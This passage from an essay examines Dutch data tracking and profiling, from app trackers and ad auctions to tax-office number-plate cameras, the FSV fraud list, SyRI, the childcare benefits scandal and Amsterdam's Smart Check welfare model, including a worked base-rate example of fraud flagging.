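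They also did not show that a hostile state had tracked soldiers in this way, although German military intelligence had reported in 2023 that Russian spies were using Tinder to get information about the war in Ukraine from politicians and army personnel. However, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reports that US Central Command, whose area includes the Gulf, disclosed "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in a letter of April 2026. Such data typically comes from phone apps and reaches buyers through data brokers. Central Command did not say who the adversaries were or whether anyone had been harmed.

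## How companies and the state use data, and whom profiling harms

Martijn and Tokmetzis also investigated what happens to data after it leaves a phone. Buitenweg (2021), in *Datamacht en tegenkracht*, reports that the pair followed the streams of data in everyday life for three years, and quotes their book's conclusion that people have completely lost control of their data. According to Martijn and Tokmetzis, people do not know which data they give away, who can access it, why others want it, or what others use it to decide about them.

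People who do not know that a decision about them relied on certain data cannot point out errors in that data, although not knowing how their data is used does not always harm them.

### From a shop's app to a profile

Tokmetzis tested 85 popular apps for De Correspondent, including one from the Bijenkorf, a Dutch department store. 24oranges' *Your phone has an auction room for spies*, an English summary of his article, explains that he used Charles, a program web developers use to intercept traffic between a device and the internet. While he looked at a laptop bag costing more than 500 euros, at least 18 advertising companies exchanged data with his phone. Within one second, the phone was in contact with servers in five countries.

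One of the companies, AppNexus, ran auctions in which advertisers bid within milliseconds to show someone an advertisement. Bidders normally receive some data about the person, such as an identifier for the phone and a rough location, even if they lose. AppNexus's presence puzzled Tokmetzis, because the Bijenkorf app showed no advertisements from other companies. It turned out that the app loaded the shop's mobile website, trackers included, so possibly nobody at the Bijenkorf had ever decided that the app needed them.

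Tokmetzis wrote that he did not know what all these trackers were doing in the app. By intercepting traffic, he could follow his data only as far as the advertising companies' servers. In 2023, journalists published a file, discovered by the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl, that gives an idea of what happens next. It came from Xandr, formerly AppNexus, and listed about 650,000 categories of people whom advertisers could target, many of them supplied by data brokers. They included Italians with money problems, pregnant women in Poland and frail elderly people in France. Nothing links Tokmetzis's laptop bag to any of these categories, but the same company handled traffic from a shop's app and, some years later, offered advertisers profiles of this kind.

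Buitenweg explains how ordinary purchases, none of them secret on its own, can put someone in a sensitive category. In 2002 the American chain Target asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, to learn more about its customers by combining the data it had on them. He found that buying unscented soap together with supplements such as magnesium, zinc and calcium was a good sign of early pregnancy, and Target sent likely mothers special offers. A teenager in Minneapolis reportedly received coupons for baby clothes before her parents knew she was pregnant. That story may be untrue, but the method does not depend on it.

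For most people, the result of such a profile is an advertisement, which does little harm. *De prijs van gratis internet* (Das, Wals and colleagues, 2025), a Rathenau Instituut study for the Dutch parliament, mentions a much worse use, in which a conservative group bought data from Grindr to find out which priests might be gay. *Extraction-by-design*, a 2026 study of baby-tracking apps, raises the possibility of discrimination that follows children as well as their parents. Cases like the one involving priests show that the data trade can do serious harm, but nobody has a good count of how often it does.

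European law restricts such tracking, yet Das and colleagues found that some apps and websites start tracking users before they agree or continue after they refuse. They think tracking is growing. The institute's director, Eefje Cuppen, describes a cookie banner that promised to respect her privacy, but when she agreed, her data was shared with more than a hundred partners. Although her figure is not strictly comparable with Tokmetzis's 18, because hers comes from a list of partners and his from measured traffic, his app test is still relevant.

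### The tax office and the number plates

When the jacket text of Martijn and Tokmetzis's book says the tax office saw your journey, it almost certainly refers to number-plate cameras, though it does not explain how the journey was seen. blog.cyberwar.nl (2014) notes that Martijn had reported at length on the tax office's use of police cameras that autumn, and that national politicians were paying attention. Wilmer Heck of NRC Handelsblad had already revealed the agreement between the police and the tax office in 2013.

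De Correspondent also interviewed the tax office's general director, Hans Blokpoel, under the headline "My mission is behavioural change". According to a summary by Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, Blokpoel regarded some loss of privacy as a necessary evil. He would not disclose which data his service used, because its enforcement strategy was secret. By then it was known that the tax office had also requested records of mobile parking payments. Those records show where a driver stopped, so the line about how you travelled fits the cameras better.

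The tax office used photographs from cameras over the main roads to check private use of company cars. Employees who drive a company car privately for more than 500 kilometres a year have to pay tax on the benefit. Those who declare that they stay under the limit may have to show a log of their trips, which an inspector could compare with the photographs.

Members of parliament asked in 2014 whether this was function creep. In Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2014), the ministers Opstelten and Dijsselbloem replied that it was not. They argued that the police gave the tax office no data, and that the tax office merely used the police's cameras to take its own pictures for its own purpose. However, the agreement of January 2011 had allowed the sharing of the "images/data" themselves. Only a new agreement in 2014 referred to sharing the cameras instead, and the change made no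 difference to the drivers being photographed.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the practice in three cases on 24 February 2017. Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik (2018) reprint one of the judgments with a commentary in *Naheffingsaanslagen op grond van Automatic Number Plate Recognition*. In that case, cameras had recorded a man's company car once in 2010 and several times in 2011 on days when, according to his log, it was somewhere else or had not moved. The court held that the tax office had interfered with drivers' private lives by systematically collecting data that led back to them, and keeping it for years, to build up a picture of where each car went. It distinguished this from making a few observations on a public road. Such interference required a law precise enough for citizens to know what the state might collect and on what conditions, but the tax office could point only to its general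 task of levying taxes and its general powers.

The inspector therefore could not use the photographs. The court sent two of the cases back for the other evidence to be reassessed. It decided the third itself, because the photographs were the only basis for the tax demands and fines in that case.

This driver's log may well have been false, which makes him an awkward example for a book about honest people's privacy. But the judges did not make his right to privacy depend on his honesty, and it did not matter to them that he had asked for the tax exemption himself. Parliament could still allow the cameras by passing a suitable law, so one commentator called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory. Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik disagree, because a proper law would have to limit what the tax office may do with the data.

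The aftermath is more worrying for drivers who had kept correct logs. The ministers had told parliament that the tax office deleted irrelevant data immediately. But in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2017), state secretary Wiebes admitted that a structured process for destroying the pictures had still been in preparation, although the tax office had destroyed irrelevant ones several times. The tax office finished wiping its central files on 4 May 2017, after the data protection authority had told it to, but individual taxpayers' files could still contain pictures.

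The number of pictures is uncertain. Slides on Zwenneblog (2017) give three billion or more a year. A news report reproduced by the campaign group Privacy First gives 130 million a year, of which the tax office kept 52 million for several years. Perhaps the larger figure covers every passing car and the smaller one only those left after a first selection, but neither source explains the difference. The slides also put the number of drivers who had declared little private use at 250,000. If all 52 million pictures had shown these drivers' cars, there would have been about 200 of each car a year. The real average was probably lower, because the tax office also used the cameras for other vehicle taxes.

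Wiebes expected to start using the cameras again soon for those other taxes, so the line on the book's jacket may still be accurate, even though the ruling had stopped their best-known use.

### How a profile can harm an honest person

In *De digitale schaduw* (2012), Tokmetzis had already warned about the categories organisations sort people into. According to the book's jacket, these categories stand for different levels of citizenship, risk, usefulness or monetary value.

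Airline meals show how such a category can count against someone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government demanded extensive data on passengers flying to the United States, including their meal orders. Buitenweg thinks it probably wanted to infer their religion. If a passenger orders a halal meal, a computer could put her in the category "Muslim", combine this with other facts and give her a higher risk score. An officer could then take her aside for questioning, even though she and the airline had given only accurate information. She would have little chance of contesting the decision because she would not know that her meal had contributed to it. In 2003 Buitenweg and a colleague asked passengers queuing at Brussels airport for the same details. Some accepted the use of meal data because of the threat of terrorism. Others had been happy to tell a travel agent that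 they ate kosher or halal, but worried about how security officials would see them. When lawmakers created a legal basis for transferring passenger data from the Netherlands in 2019, they excluded meal orders.

FSV, the fraud list of the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), used less technology. Officials recorded signs of possible fraud in it from 2012 to 2020. According to the Belastingdienst, some people were on the list because another citizen had reported them, and others because of a request for information. A document from the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2023), warns that if officials selected people merely for being on the list, they ignored the context and might wrongly stigmatise them. The tax office later informed more than 270,000 people that they had been on it. To protect informants' privacy, it at first sent no letter to people whom another citizen had reported, so those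 people had to wait longer for a chance to object.

Even a good score produces many such mistakes when fraud is rare. In an invented example, a city pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1 per cent commit fraud. Its model catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the honest recipients.

| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
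| Honest recipients | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged people, about 15 per cent, have committed fraud, even though the model classifies 95 per cent of honest recipients correctly. Honest recipients outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. If 20 per cent of recipients committed fraud, about 82 per cent of the people flagged by the same model would be fraudsters.

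The best case for profiling also rests on these figures. If the city had enough staff for 5,850 checks and chose people at random, it would find about 59 fraudsters instead of 900 and would check more honest people. No tax office can examine every return closely either, and undetected fraud costs honest taxpayers money. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, examined how far the tax office's risk models reduced the gap between tax owed and tax paid, as well as the models' unwanted side effects.

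How much the 4,950 honest people are harmed depends mostly on what the city does next. A letter asking for a bank statement is a nuisance, but if the city stops payments before it investigates, some of them will not be able to pay the rent. The harm also depends on whether the same people are flagged repeatedly. If the errors fell at random every year, an honest recipient could expect a wrongful check about once in twenty years. But a model scores traits that change slowly, such as household or work history, so it may flag the same honest people year after year. A city that checks only the people its model flags will also never find the 100 fraudsters the model missed.

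### SyRI, the benefits scandal and Amsterdam

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked several agencies' data on matters such as work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government used it in poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court objected to the amount of data involved and the secrecy of the model, and found the law not transparent or verifiable enough to justify so large an intrusion. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. They found a risk of discrimination that outsiders could not check, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The case contains little evidence about what happened to the people SyRI flagged.

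In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax office, which also paid out childcare allowances, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. Data and a model both played a part. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office had used applicants' nationality in a model that selected applications for checks. It also found that in 2018 the tax office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch people, which it should have deleted in 2014.

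The model picked out applications for a check, but officials ruined families by applying a rule under which parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also considered many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and therefore refused them a reasonable repayment plan. Sometimes officials found suspects without an algorithm. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowances officials had stopped because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. The data and the model help explain why parents with a foreign background were hit so often, while the severity came mainly from the rules and from the officials and judges who applied them.

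The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2023), Socialist Party MPs said that repairing the damage was allowed to cost seven billion euros, and complained that tax officials had kept using the FSV list after it was declared unlawful. In March 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026), the data protection authority, found that the tax office had visibly improved how it organises privacy protection but still had a considerable number of problems.

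Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. The city took advice on fairness, tested for bias and left out nationality, gender and age. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. It was trained on past investigations, and other facts about a person can partly stand in for nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less, which reduced the bias in tests. But in a 2023 trial on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

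Here the fault lay in the model and the records it learned from, and the harm was small because the city measured the errors and abandoned the model. The trial also weakened the practical case for using it, since a score that does no better than a caseworker saves neither money nor honest applicants' time. Applicants can still be profiled, because caseworkers went back to deciding for themselves whose application looked suspicious, and their hunches are also predictions from limited data. Those hunches are harder to test than Smart Check was, because nobody can rerun a caseworker's judgment on the same thousand applications with the nationalities changed.
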